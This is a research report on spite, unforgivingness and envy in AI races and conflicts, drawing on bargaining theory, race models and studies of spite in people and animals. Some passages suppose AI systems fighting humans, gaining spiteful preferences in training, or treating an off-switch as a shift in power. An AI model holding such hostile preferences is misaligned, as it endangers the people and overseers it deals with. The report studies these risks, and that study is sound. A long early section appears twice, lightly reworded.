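# Spite, unforgivingness and other conflict-prone preferences in AI races

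## What standard models of races and conflict assume

Conflict-prone preferences reduce the range of outcomes an agent would rather have than a fight. One example is spite, the wish to see another agent's preferences frustrated. Another is unforgivingness, which makes an agent prefer punishing its counterpart indefinitely to accepting any settlement but the one it wanted. Such preferences matter for artificial intelligence because people, firms and states are competing to build it, and some of them may dislike a rival enough to accept losses to see it fail. AI systems may also come to bargain and compete on their own behalf, and they may care about more than their own gains.

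Most theorists of races and wars leave out spite, unforgivingness and similar preferences. They usually assume that each side cares about what it gets, and about its rival only so far as the rival can help or hinder it. This simplification is useful because it shows that a lot of trouble can arise between parties who bear each other no ill will.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

Standard models of races and conflict assume that an agent's utility depends only on its own material payoff. Material payoff is what the agent gets for itself (money, territory, resources), leaving aside any feeling about what others get. Utility is a number that represents how much the agent prefers an outcome, all things considered. Under uncertainty, an agent that maximises expected utility works out a total for each action by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and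 adding up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total.

A game is a situation in which each agent's result depends partly on what the others do. A best response is the action that gives an agent the most utility, given the others' actions. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which every agent is playing a best response to the others, so no agent can gain by changing its action alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, and the classic example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. The table below shows this game with illustrative numbers. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

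| Prisoner's Dilemma | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is therefore Row's best response whatever Column does, and the same holds for Column. In the only equilibrium, both defect and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

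Chicken has a different structure. Two drivers head straight at each other, and each would like the other to turn aside.

| Chicken | Column swerves | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **Row dares** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Here each driver does best by doing the opposite of what the other will do. Without randomising, there are two equilibria, each with one driver daring and the other swerving, and each driver prefers the one in which they dare.

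Both are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. In a zero-sum game, such as two people playing poker for money, one side wins whatever the other loses, so no deal can improve on the game for both. War is usually a mixed-motive game, because each side wants more of the prize but both want to limit the damage and expense.

### The puzzle of costly conflict

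Those costs make war hard to explain. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) is the classic statement of this problem. Suppose two parties must divide $100. If they agree on a split, they keep the money. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at the whole sum, which makes fighting worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Any split that gives each party more than $30 is better for both than fighting. In whole dollars, these splits run from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. They make up the settlement range, which exists because fighting would waste $40 that the parties could have shared.

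Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same argument to a conflict between humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power. If each side has an even chance of winning and the war destroys a fifth of the resources, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original total from fighting. Both sides would do better with any division that gives each more than 0.4.

Fearon points out that even if two governments both prefer war to the status quo, there should still be some third arrangement that both prefer to war. Their preference for war over the status quo therefore doesn't explain why they fight. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* calls conflict costly if all the agents involved would have preferred some other available outcome to the one it ends in. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities.) An explanation of costly conflict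 has to show why the parties miss the better outcome.

For this result, Fearon explicitly assumes that there is a true probability that each side would win, that the prize is divisible, and that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. He also notes that war is inefficient unless states enjoy fighting as an end in itself. Hostile preferences fall under that exception, which he does not pursue.

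### Why rational parties fight anyway

One explanation is private information. If both parties in the $100 example are sure they would win, each values fighting at $80, and no split can satisfy them both. But two rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate of the odds, so if they disagree, one must know something the other doesn't. Fearon argues that they don't simply share what they know because each also wants a good deal, and so has reason to bluff about its strength or hide it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan, but just announcing the quality of its forces would not have convinced the Russians, and explaining the plan might have ruined it.

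AI systems could make this problem worse or better. Goldstein expects it to be worse between AIs and humans, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there are no earlier wars between the two to judge from. Clifton suggests that advanced systems might reduce it by letting their counterparts inspect copies of them, which no government can do, though early systems may lack the skill or time to arrange this.

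Even parties who agree on the odds may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to, and repeated interaction doesn't help, because the one who trusts wrongly may be killed the first time. Shifts in power create a similar problem. A declining state may attack now because a rising one cannot commit to being generous later. Goldstein thinks this is a particular danger with AI systems whose capabilities may jump. An agreement to let such a system improve itself, or to fit it with an off-switch, would itself shift the balance of power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post that applies Fearon's framework to states, likewise treats commitment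 as the larger worry and sees a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

Fearon's remaining explanation is that some prizes cannot be divided. For example, only one prince can sit on a throne. He finds this explanation less convincing, since rivals can usually pay each other in money, trade one issue against another, or draw lots. However, the loser of a draw may decide to fight after all. Powell (2006) concludes that indivisibility is a commitment problem, not a separate explanation for war.

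Clifton adds miscoordination to these causes of conflict. Parties may fail to settle on the same peaceful outcome even when several are available and credible. In the Chicken table, if Row believes that Column will swerve with probability q, daring is worth 4q to Row and swerving is worth 2 + q, so daring is better whenever q is above two thirds. If both drivers are that optimistic, both dare and crash, though neither has made an error in reasoning. Commitments can conflict in the same way when two parties each bind themselves in advance to accept only certain settlements and their lists do not overlap. Making promises more credible will not solve this, because each side may have to commit before it knows what the other has done.

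Clifton argues informally that this list covers every way expected-utility maximisers can end up in costly conflict, apart from a few implausible edge cases. Actual wars may have other causes. Fearon, for example, sets aside irrational leaders and leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while their citizens suffer the harm.

### Races between self-interested competitors

A race here means a contest in which the first to finish gains an advantage and competitors can gain speed by giving up safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early formal model of such a race to build AI, in which teams can improve their chances of winning by skimping on precautions.

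A made-up example shows why competitors with no hostility might do this. Two labs compete for a prize worth 100, and the loser gets nothing. A disaster destroys the prize.

- If both are careful, each has an even chance and there is no disaster, so each expects 50.
- If one rushes, it wins 80 percent of the time but creates a 20 percent risk of disaster. It expects 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64, and the careful lab expects 0.8 × 0.2 × 100 = 16.
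- If both rush, the odds are even again and the risk is 40 percent, so each expects 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30.

The race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If its rival is careful, a lab gets 64 by rushing and 50 by being careful. If its rival rushes, it gets 30 by rushing and 16 by being careful. Neither lab wishes the other harm, but a lab that loses gets nothing whether the winner succeeds or causes a disaster, so it has little reason to care which happens.

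The conclusion depends on the numbers. If the risk when both labs rush rises to 70 percent, each expects only 15 from that outcome. A lab whose rival rushes then does slightly better by staying careful, so the game becomes Chicken. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the real-world case for racing as a Prisoner's Dilemma and rejects it, arguing that advocates overrate the prize, underrate the dangers, and overlook how far racing provokes others to race.

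More careful models support both parts of this. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), each lab gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise the labs' joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario and sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs spend half their computing power on research. The model is useful for explaining why the labs move too fast. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its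 own research added. In the model, the labs would then slow to the coordinated pace.

Self-interest can also produce restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms whose capabilities may exceed a steadily advancing safety threshold. The firms race when exceeding the threshold carries a low risk of disaster and pace themselves when the risk is high. At intermediate risk, either pattern can sustain itself.

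This kind of restraint is fragile, though. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic indicated that they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from those remarks and studies firms that would each like to stop if the other did. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. The paper then adds a delay in noticing and some suspicion that the rival is a type that never stops. In one version of that model, when trust is low enough, the race continues until disaster in every equilibrium, even if neither firm is that type.

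There is less experimental evidence on people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The round payoffs, which *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reproduces for a study of language models, also favoured Unsafe. Against a Safe rival, Unsafe earned 2.4 and Safe earned 1.0. Against an Unsafe rival, they earned 2.0 and 0.6. But Unsafe development carried a growing risk of a setback for whoever won.

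The experimenters' preregistered hypotheses failed. Participants did not choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their measured attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. Exploratory analysis of 338 participants found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had just done so, and that falling behind had a similar effect. I would not rely heavily on these exploratory results, because they emerged only after the planned tests had failed.

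## What standard models of races and conflict assume

Conflict-prone preferences reduce the number of outcomes that an agent prefers to conflict. One example is spite, the wish to see another agent's preferences frustrated. Another is unforgivingness, which makes an agent prefer punishing its counterpart indefinitely to accepting any settlement other than the one it wanted. These preferences matter for artificial intelligence because people, firms and states are competing to build it, and some of them may dislike a rival enough to accept losses to make it fail. AI systems may also come to bargain and compete on their own behalf, and they may not care only about their own gains.

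Most theorists of races and wars leave out preferences such as spite and unforgivingness. They usually assume that each side cares about what it gets for itself, and about its rival only because the rival can help or hinder it. This simplification is useful because it shows that a lot of trouble can arise even between parties who bear each other no ill will.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

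An agent's material payoff is what it gets for itself, such as money, territory or resources, regardless of how it feels about what others get. Its utility is a number that represents how much it prefers an outcome, all things considered. An agent that maximises expected utility weights the utility of each possible outcome of an action by that outcome's probability, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. In the standard models, utility depends only on the agent's own material payoff.

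A game is a situation in which each agent's result depends partly on what the others do. An agent's best response is the action that gives it the most utility, given the others' actions. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent is playing a best response to the others, so none can gain by changing its action alone. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it, and the Prisoner's Dilemma is the classic example. The table below shows it with illustrative numbers, where the first figure in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

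| Prisoner's Dilemma | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore Row's best response whatever Column does, and the same holds for Column. In the only equilibrium, both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both cooperated.

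Chicken has a different structure. Two drivers head straight at each other, and each would like the other to turn aside.

| Chicken | Column swerves | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Row dares | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |

Here a driver's best response is to dare if the other will swerve and to swerve if the other will dare. If neither driver chooses at random, there are two equilibria, each with one driver daring and the other swerving. Each driver prefers the equilibrium in which they are the one who dares.

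Standard models of races and conflict are mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly conflict and partly coincide. In a zero-sum game, such as two people playing poker for money, whatever one side wins the other loses. No deal can make both better off than playing, so they have nothing to negotiate. War is usually mixed-motive, because each side wants more of the prize but both want to limit the losses from fighting.

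### The puzzle of costly conflict

War is hard to explain because it is costly. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) is the classic statement of this problem. Suppose two parties must divide $100. If they agree on a split, they keep it. Otherwise, each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance at the whole sum, so fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Both are therefore better off with any split that gives each of them more than $30. In whole dollars, these splits run from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. They make up the settlement range, which exists because fighting would cost the parties $40 that they could have shared.

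Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the same argument to a conflict between humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power. If each side has an even chance of winning and the war destroys a fifth of the resources, each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original total from fighting. Both would do better with any peaceful division that gives each more than 0.4.

Fearon points out that even if two governments both prefer war to the status quo, there should still be some third arrangement that both prefer to war. Preferring war to the status quo therefore doesn't explain why they fight. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* defines costly conflict as conflict that ends in one outcome when all the agents involved would have preferred another. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities.) An explanation of costly conflict has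 to show why the parties miss the better outcome.

To get his result, Fearon explicitly assumes that there is a true probability that each side would win, that the prize is divisible, and that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. He also notes in passing that war is inefficient unless states enjoy fighting as an end in itself. He does not pursue this exception, which is close to the one that hostile preferences create.

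### Why rational parties fight anyway

One explanation is private information. If both parties in the $100 example are sure they would win, each values fighting at $80, and no split can satisfy them. But two rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate of the odds, so they must disagree because one knows something the other doesn't. Fearon argues that they don't simply share this information because each side also wants a good deal, and so has reason to bluff about its strength or hide it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan, but just announcing the quality of its forces would not have convinced the Russians, and explaining the plan might have ruined it.

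Goldstein expects this problem to be worse between AIs and humans, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and there are no past wars between them to judge from. Clifton raises the possibility that advanced AI systems could reduce it by letting their counterparts inspect copies of them, which no government can do, though early systems may lack the skill or time to arrange this.

Parties that agree on the odds may still be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to, and repeated interaction doesn't help, because the one who trusts wrongly may be killed in the first round. Shifts in power create a similar problem, since a declining state may attack now because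 a rising one cannot commit to being generous later. Goldstein thinks this is a particular danger with AI systems, whose capabilities may jump. An agreement to let such a system improve itself, or to fit it with an off-switch, would itself shift the balance of power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a forum post that applies Fearon's framework, likewise treats commitment as the larger worry and argues that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant.

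Fearon's remaining explanation is that some prizes cannot be divided, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. He finds this less convincing because rivals can usually pay each other, trade one issue against another, or draw lots. However, the loser of a draw may still decide to fight. Powell (2006) concludes that indivisibility is really a commitment problem, so it does not offer a separate solution to the puzzle.

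Clifton adds miscoordination to these. The parties may fail to settle on the same peaceful outcome even when such outcomes are available and credible. In the Chicken table, if Row believes that Column will swerve with probability q, daring is worth 4q to Row and swerving is worth 2 + q, so daring is better whenever q is above two thirds. If both drivers are that optimistic, both dare and crash, although each chose correctly given what it believed. Commitments can conflict in the same way when two parties each bind themselves in advance to accept only certain settlements and no settlement is acceptable to both. Better means of making promises credible will not solve this, because each side may have to commit before it knows what the other has done.

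Clifton argues informally that a taxonomy along these lines covers every way expected-utility maximisers can end up in costly conflict, apart from a few implausible edge cases. Actual wars may have other causes, such as irrational leaders or leaders who benefit from a war while their citizens suffer for it, both of which Fearon sets aside.

### Races between self-interested competitors

In this report, a race is a contest in which competitors benefit from being first and can gain speed by giving up safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of such a race to build AI, in which teams can improve their chances of winning by skimping on precautions.

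A made-up example shows why competitors with no hostility might do this. Two labs compete for a prize worth 100, and the loser gets nothing. A disaster destroys the prize.

- If both are careful, each has an even chance and there is no disaster, so each expects 50.
- If one rushes, it wins 80 percent of the time but creates a 20 percent risk of disaster. It expects 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 = 64, and the careful lab expects 0.8 × 0.2 × 100 = 16.
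- If both rush, the odds are even again and the risk is 40 percent, so each expects 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30.

If the rival is careful, a lab's payoff is 64 for rushing and 50 for being careful. If the rival rushes, the payoffs are 30 and 16, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Neither lab wishes the other harm, but the losing lab gets nothing whether the winner succeeds or causes a disaster, so it has no stake in which of these happens.

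The conclusion depends on the numbers. If the risk from two rushing labs rises to 70 percent, each lab's expected payoff when both rush falls to 15. A lab whose rival rushes then does slightly better by staying careful, which makes the game Chicken. People also dispute whether the real contest is a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing as a Prisoner's Dilemma and then rejects it, arguing that racing is dangerous, that its upside may be smaller than advocates think, and that it makes opponents more likely to race.

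More careful models also give labs a reason to rush. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes that each lab gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. Three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises the labs' joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 percent. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a published scenario and sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs spend half their computing power on research. The model is more useful for explaining why labs rush. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger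 its own research added, and in the model the labs would then slow to the coordinated pace.

Self-interest can also produce restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms whose capabilities can exceed a steadily rising safety threshold. The firms race if exceeding the threshold carries a low risk of disaster and pace themselves if the risk is high. At intermediate risk, either pattern can persist.

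This restraint is fragile, though. In January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both indicated that they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from those remarks and ask when firms that would each stop if the other did will actually stop. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, competition pushes the technology only up to a definite threshold. They then add a delay in noticing that the other has stopped, and some suspicion that the rival is a type that never stops. In one version of that model, when trust is low enough, the firms continue until disaster in every equilibrium. This can happen even if neither firm is the type that never stops, as long as each thinks the other might well be.

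There is less experimental evidence on people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more each round. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reproduces the payoffs for a study of language models, gives them as 2.4 for Unsafe and 1.0 for Safe against a Safe rival, and 2.0 and 0.6 against an Unsafe one. However, Unsafe development carried a growing risk of a setback for whoever won.

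The experimenters' preregistered hypotheses were not supported. Unsafe play did not differ significantly between maximum risks of 60 and 90 percent, and participants' measured attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. An exploratory analysis of 338 participants did find that people were more likely to choose Unsafe just after their rival had, and that those who were behind chose it more than those ahead. Someone who chooses Unsafe after a rival does may be trying to keep up or to get even, and the choice looks the same either way. Corner-cutting by itself is poor evidence of hostility, since self-interest alone can explain much of it.

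### What counts as a non-standard preference

Relative to these models, a preference is non-standard when utility depends on something besides the agent's own material payoff, such as a rival's outcome, a past wrong, or the agent's rank. Liking risk is also non-standard, as when an agent prefers an even chance of everything or nothing to a certain half. Goodwill is non-standard too. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms counted losses to society as well as their own.

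None of this has to be irrational. Expected-utility theory requires an agent's preferences to be consistent, but it does not restrict what they are about. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C, and similar conditions apply to choices between gambles. Suppose that Row, in the earlier Chicken table, subtracts three quarters of Column's payoff from its own. If Column dares, swerving is now worth 2 − 3 = −1 to Row, and crashing is worth 0. If Column swerves, daring is worth 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 to Row, and swerving is worth 3 − 2.25 = 0.75. Row should therefore dare whatever Column does. If Column has the same kind of preferences, both dare and crash, although each would still have preferred that both swerve. The change in preferences has turned Chicken into a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though the physical situation is the same and both agents are consistent.

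An extremely hostile agent may be no worse off for fighting. Clifton considers such extremes unlikely on their face and gives more weight to milder hostility, which reduces the room for agreement without eliminating it. A bluff, a broken promise or a failure to coordinate is then more likely to end in conflict.

The people, firms and states that build AI could have conflict-prone preferences, and so could the AI systems themselves. Fearon treats a state as a single actor with one set of preferences, and the race models treat a lab the same way, though in practice a grudge may belong to one leader or to a whole institution. Clifton models advanced AI systems as expected-utility maximisers, which is an idealisation, and suggests that they could acquire conflict-prone preferences from training that rewards beating an opponent, or by generalising incorrectly from human preferences.

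## What spite is, and what only looks like it

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if it has an intrinsic motive to frustrate other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. The motive is intrinsic if the agent values the frustration for its own sake, not for what it brings about. The definition includes agents that become spiteful only when something triggers them.

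Kinds of spite differ by target. An agent with generalised spite values thwarting others, whoever they are. A vengeful or retributive agent values harming those it thinks have wronged it or broken a norm. An agent with group-specific spite values harming anyone it associates with a particular group. Macé and colleagues think that generalised spite is rare in humans and that a desire to punish wrongdoers is ubiquitous, so generalised spite is probably the least realistic kind, though it is the easiest to model.

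Taylor, in *Measurement Research Agenda*, defines vengefulness as spite towards agents that a system believes have wronged or harmed it, so a system that blames the wrong party is still vengeful. Taylor also says that an AI system has a preference only if it chooses actions that it believes will make the preferred outcome more likely. It must do this across a wide range of contexts, including some unlike its training, so a single nasty act is far from enough.

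### The spite coefficient

The simplest way to put spite into a model is to subtract some fraction of the rival's payoff:

utility = own payoff − σ × rival's payoff

The spite coefficient, σ, is the weight the agent puts on its rival's loss. At σ = 0 the agent is self-interested, as in the standard models, and a negative σ means goodwill. At σ = 1 the agent cares only about the gap between itself and its rival. Row had a σ of 3/4 in the altered version of Chicken above.

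Suppose that two players hold 10 each, and one of them may pay 1 to destroy 6 of the other's. If that player does nothing, its utility is 10 − 10σ. If it pays, the players have 9 and 4, and its utility is 9 − 4σ. Paying is therefore better if σ is greater than 1/6. In general, a spiteful agent will pay a cost c to inflict a loss h whenever σ is greater than c/h. The highest price an agent will pay, divided by the loss it inflicts, therefore gives an estimate of its σ.

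Literary Hub's *On Spite* retells a folk tale in which a magical being grants a man one wish, but his hated neighbour will get double. The man wishes to be blind in one eye. If an eye is worth the same to both men, his σ is above 1/2. The tale also fits the psychologist David Marcus's definition, on which a spiteful act harms both the person who does it and the victim. Macé and colleagues don't require the act to harm the person who does it. This seems the better choice, because accepting harm to oneself is evidence about the motive, not part of it. A man who would blind his neighbour only if it did him no harm is still spiteful, though his σ may be smaller.

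But the cost of harming others greatly affects how well an experiment can measure σ. In *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, Kimbrough and Reiss (2012) gave people repeated chances to harm anonymous others at no cost, in a way that the victims could not recognise as spite. Harm that costs nothing can show that σ is above zero, but not how far above. In *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024) charged participants one point for every three they took from a partner, so a player with σ below 1/3 should not take any. Participants could also give points at the same rate, because many earlier experiments let people only do harm or do nothing, and some people may choose harm out of boredom.

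The formula is narrower than the definition. It uses the rival's payoff as a stand-in for the rival's preferences, which fails if the rival cares about something else. For example, an agent can frustrate a neighbour by felling a tree the neighbour loves, even if the neighbour loses no money. The formula also describes only generalised spite if σ is constant. For a vengeful agent, σ is zero or negative until the agent believes someone has done wrong. For an agent with group-specific spite, σ depends on who the rival is.

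### Ill will that depends on the other's character

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, has a way to let σ vary. Each player i weights another player j's payoff by

(a_i + λ·a_j) / (1 + λ)

Here a_i is the player's own disposition, which lies between −1 and 1 and is negative for a spiteful player. The player estimates the other's disposition as a_j, and λ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much that estimate matters. The spite coefficient is the weight the player puts on the other's payoff, with its sign reversed.

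Levine uses a λ of 0.45 and gives spiteful, normal and altruistic players dispositions of −0.9, −0.22 and 0.29. With these numbers, a normal player has a σ of about 0.06 towards someone they know to be altruistic and about 0.43 towards someone they know to be spiteful (own calculation). In the burning example, where the threshold is 1/6, the normal player would burn the spiteful player's money but not the altruist's. Even the altruist has a slightly positive σ, about 0.08, towards the spiteful player.

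Levine needed λ because a fixed weight could not explain how people play the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other player, the responder, rejects the proposal. Levine took 130 proposals for dividing $10 and rounded the proposers' demands to $5, $6 or $7. Responders rejected about a third of the $7 demands. A fixed weight can match that rate only if the normal players, about half of the population, are indifferent between accepting the remaining $3 and rejecting it. That requires 3 − 7σ = 0, so σ = 3/7.

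But the proposers come from the same population. With a σ of 3/7 and a 65 percent chance of acceptance, demanding $7 is worth 0.65 × (7 − 3/7 × 3) = $3.71. Demanding $6, with an 80 percent chance, is worth 0.8 × (6 − 3/7 × 4) = $3.43. Normal players should therefore demand $7, yet $6 was the most common demand. People looked more spiteful when they responded than when they proposed. A positive λ explains the difference, because responders take a greedy demand as a sign of a spiteful proposer, which raises their σ. Levine tried several other distributions of fixed weights, and none fitted either.

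This kind of ill will is similar to vengefulness but not the same. Levine's players react to what they think the other person is like, and an act matters only as evidence of that. They would resent a stranger with a reputation for cruelty who had never harmed them. They would not hold a bad act against a friend if it taught them nothing new about the friend's character, whereas a vengeful person might.

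### Envy and the wish to be ahead

An envious person minds having less than someone else. Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, include this in a model of people who dislike unequal outcomes. For two players with payoffs x_i and x_j, player i's utility is

U_i = x_i − α·max(x_j − x_i, 0) − β·max(x_i − x_j, 0)

The α term applies when the player is behind and the β term when the player is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α, so people dislike being ahead no more than they dislike being behind, and may not mind it at all.

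In the burning example, such a player has a utility of 10 from doing nothing and 9 − 5β from burning, which is at most 9. The player doesn't burn, however large α is, because nobody is ahead. But if the rival holds 20, burning cuts the gap from 10 to 5, and the player burns if α is greater than 1/5. As long as the player stays behind, envy of strength α produces the same choices as a σ of α/(1 + α). Envy and spite can lead to different choices only when the players are level or the envious one is ahead.

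Some people also like being ahead, which in this model means a negative β. Fehr and Schmidt believe that such people exist but leave them out because including them would barely change the results of the experiments they discuss. Others may care only about coming first, whatever the margin. The table shows when a player with 10 would give up 1 to destroy 6 of a rival's holdings (own calculation).

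| Motive | Rival holds 10 | Rival holds 20 | Rival holds 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | No | No | No |
| Generalised spite | If σ > 1/6 | If σ > 1/6 | If σ > 1/6 |
| Fehr–Schmidt envy | No | If α > 1/5 | No |
| Wish to be first | If first place is worth more than 1 | No | No |

The table omits the player who wants as large a lead as possible, because that player can behave the same way as a spiteful one in all three columns. Telling them apart requires a case where one player can hurt the other without changing the score. For example, a person who only wants to be richer than a neighbour gains nothing by felling a tree that the neighbour loves but could never sell, while a spiteful person might fell it anyway.

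### Sadism, punishment and biological spite

A sadist wants someone to suffer, while a spiteful agent wants someone's preferences frustrated. Most cruelty causes suffering and frustrates preferences, since people generally want not to suffer, but either can occur alone. Someone who secretly thwarts a dead enemy's last wishes is spiteful, although the enemy feels nothing. So is someone who refuses to hurt a masochist just to deny them what they want. The difference could matter for AI systems, because a rival can thwart a system's goals whether or not the system can suffer.

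Punishment is harder to tell from spite, because the punisher also intends harm. The article *Punishment* starts from Clutton-Brock and Parker's classic definition, in which the victim of a cheat accepts a temporary loss to reduce the cheat's payoff, and the cheat then behaves more cooperatively, which leaves the punisher better off. Punishing for the sake of that later benefit is called instrumental punishment. Watson and colleagues also distinguish the punisher, who uses harm as a means, from the spiteful person, for whom it is the end. Instrumental punishment need not be benign. Jensen (2010) points out in *Punishment and spite, the dark side of cooperation* that it can also intimidate others into doing almost anything.

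Researchers disagree about how to label even simple cases. Jensen, Call and Tomasello, in *Chimpanzees are vengeful but not spiteful*, found that captive chimpanzees knocked away another chimpanzee's food if it had stolen theirs, but not if they were merely worse off. Watson and colleagues call this behavior punishment. They call capuchin monkeys spiteful, because the capuchins were as likely to deprive a partner that simply had more food as one that had taken theirs. Under this report's definitions, vengefulness is a kind of spite, so a vengeful chimpanzee would be spiteful, but one that only wanted to discourage theft would not. The capuchins look more envious than spiteful, since they were reacting to having less.

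Biologists define spite differently. Following W. D. Hamilton's work in 1970, they call a behaviour spiteful if it lowers the lifetime fitness of both the actor and the recipient, where fitness means the number of offspring that survive to adulthood. This definition doesn't depend on motive, so even a bacterium could be spiteful.

*Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) starts from Hamilton's rule, which says that selection favours a behaviour if −C + RB is positive. C is the cost to the actor, B is the effect on the recipient, and R is their genetic relatedness. B is negative when the recipient is harmed, so for selection to favour costly harm, R must also be negative. This happens when the actor is less genetically similar to its victims than to the others who benefit from the reduced competition.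 With a cost of 1 and a harm of 6, R would have to be below −1/6. Negative relatedness has the same mathematical role as σ, but it weights surviving offspring.

Patel and colleagues count harm as selfish if the actor ends up benefiting from it. Some biologists had thought that animals might hold larger territories than they need out of spite, to shut others out. In Patel and colleagues' model, the holder's own offspring then face less competition, so the behaviour is selfish. A human act can be selfish in this biological sense and still be spiteful in the psychological one, as when a merchant ruins a competitor out of hatred and raises a larger family on the proceeds.

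### Hard cases

When a responder in the ultimatum game turns down $2 out of $10, generalised spite explains the refusal if σ is above 1/4, and envy explains it if α is above 1/3. The responder may also want to punish an insult, or to earn a reputation that will bring better offers later. Playing the game once and anonymously removes the reputational motive, and having a computer choose the split at random removes the insult. If the responder still refuses, the burning game with equal holdings can help separate envy from spite.

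Yamagishi, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural Differences and Neural Substrates of Altruistic and Spiteful Punishment*, tested whether people who rejected unfair offers would also punish someone who had broken a norm at a third party's expense. Those who did, whom they call altruistic punishers, behaved pro-socially in other games, while the rest, whom they call spiteful, behaved selfishly. The test separates two groups of people, but it does not show that altruistic punishers are free of spite in the sense of Macé and colleagues, which includes a wish to harm norm-breakers. In four studies, Martínez and Maner found that people who scored higher on spite as a personality trait were more willing to pay to punish selfishness towards others. A desire for retribution statistically accounted for the link.

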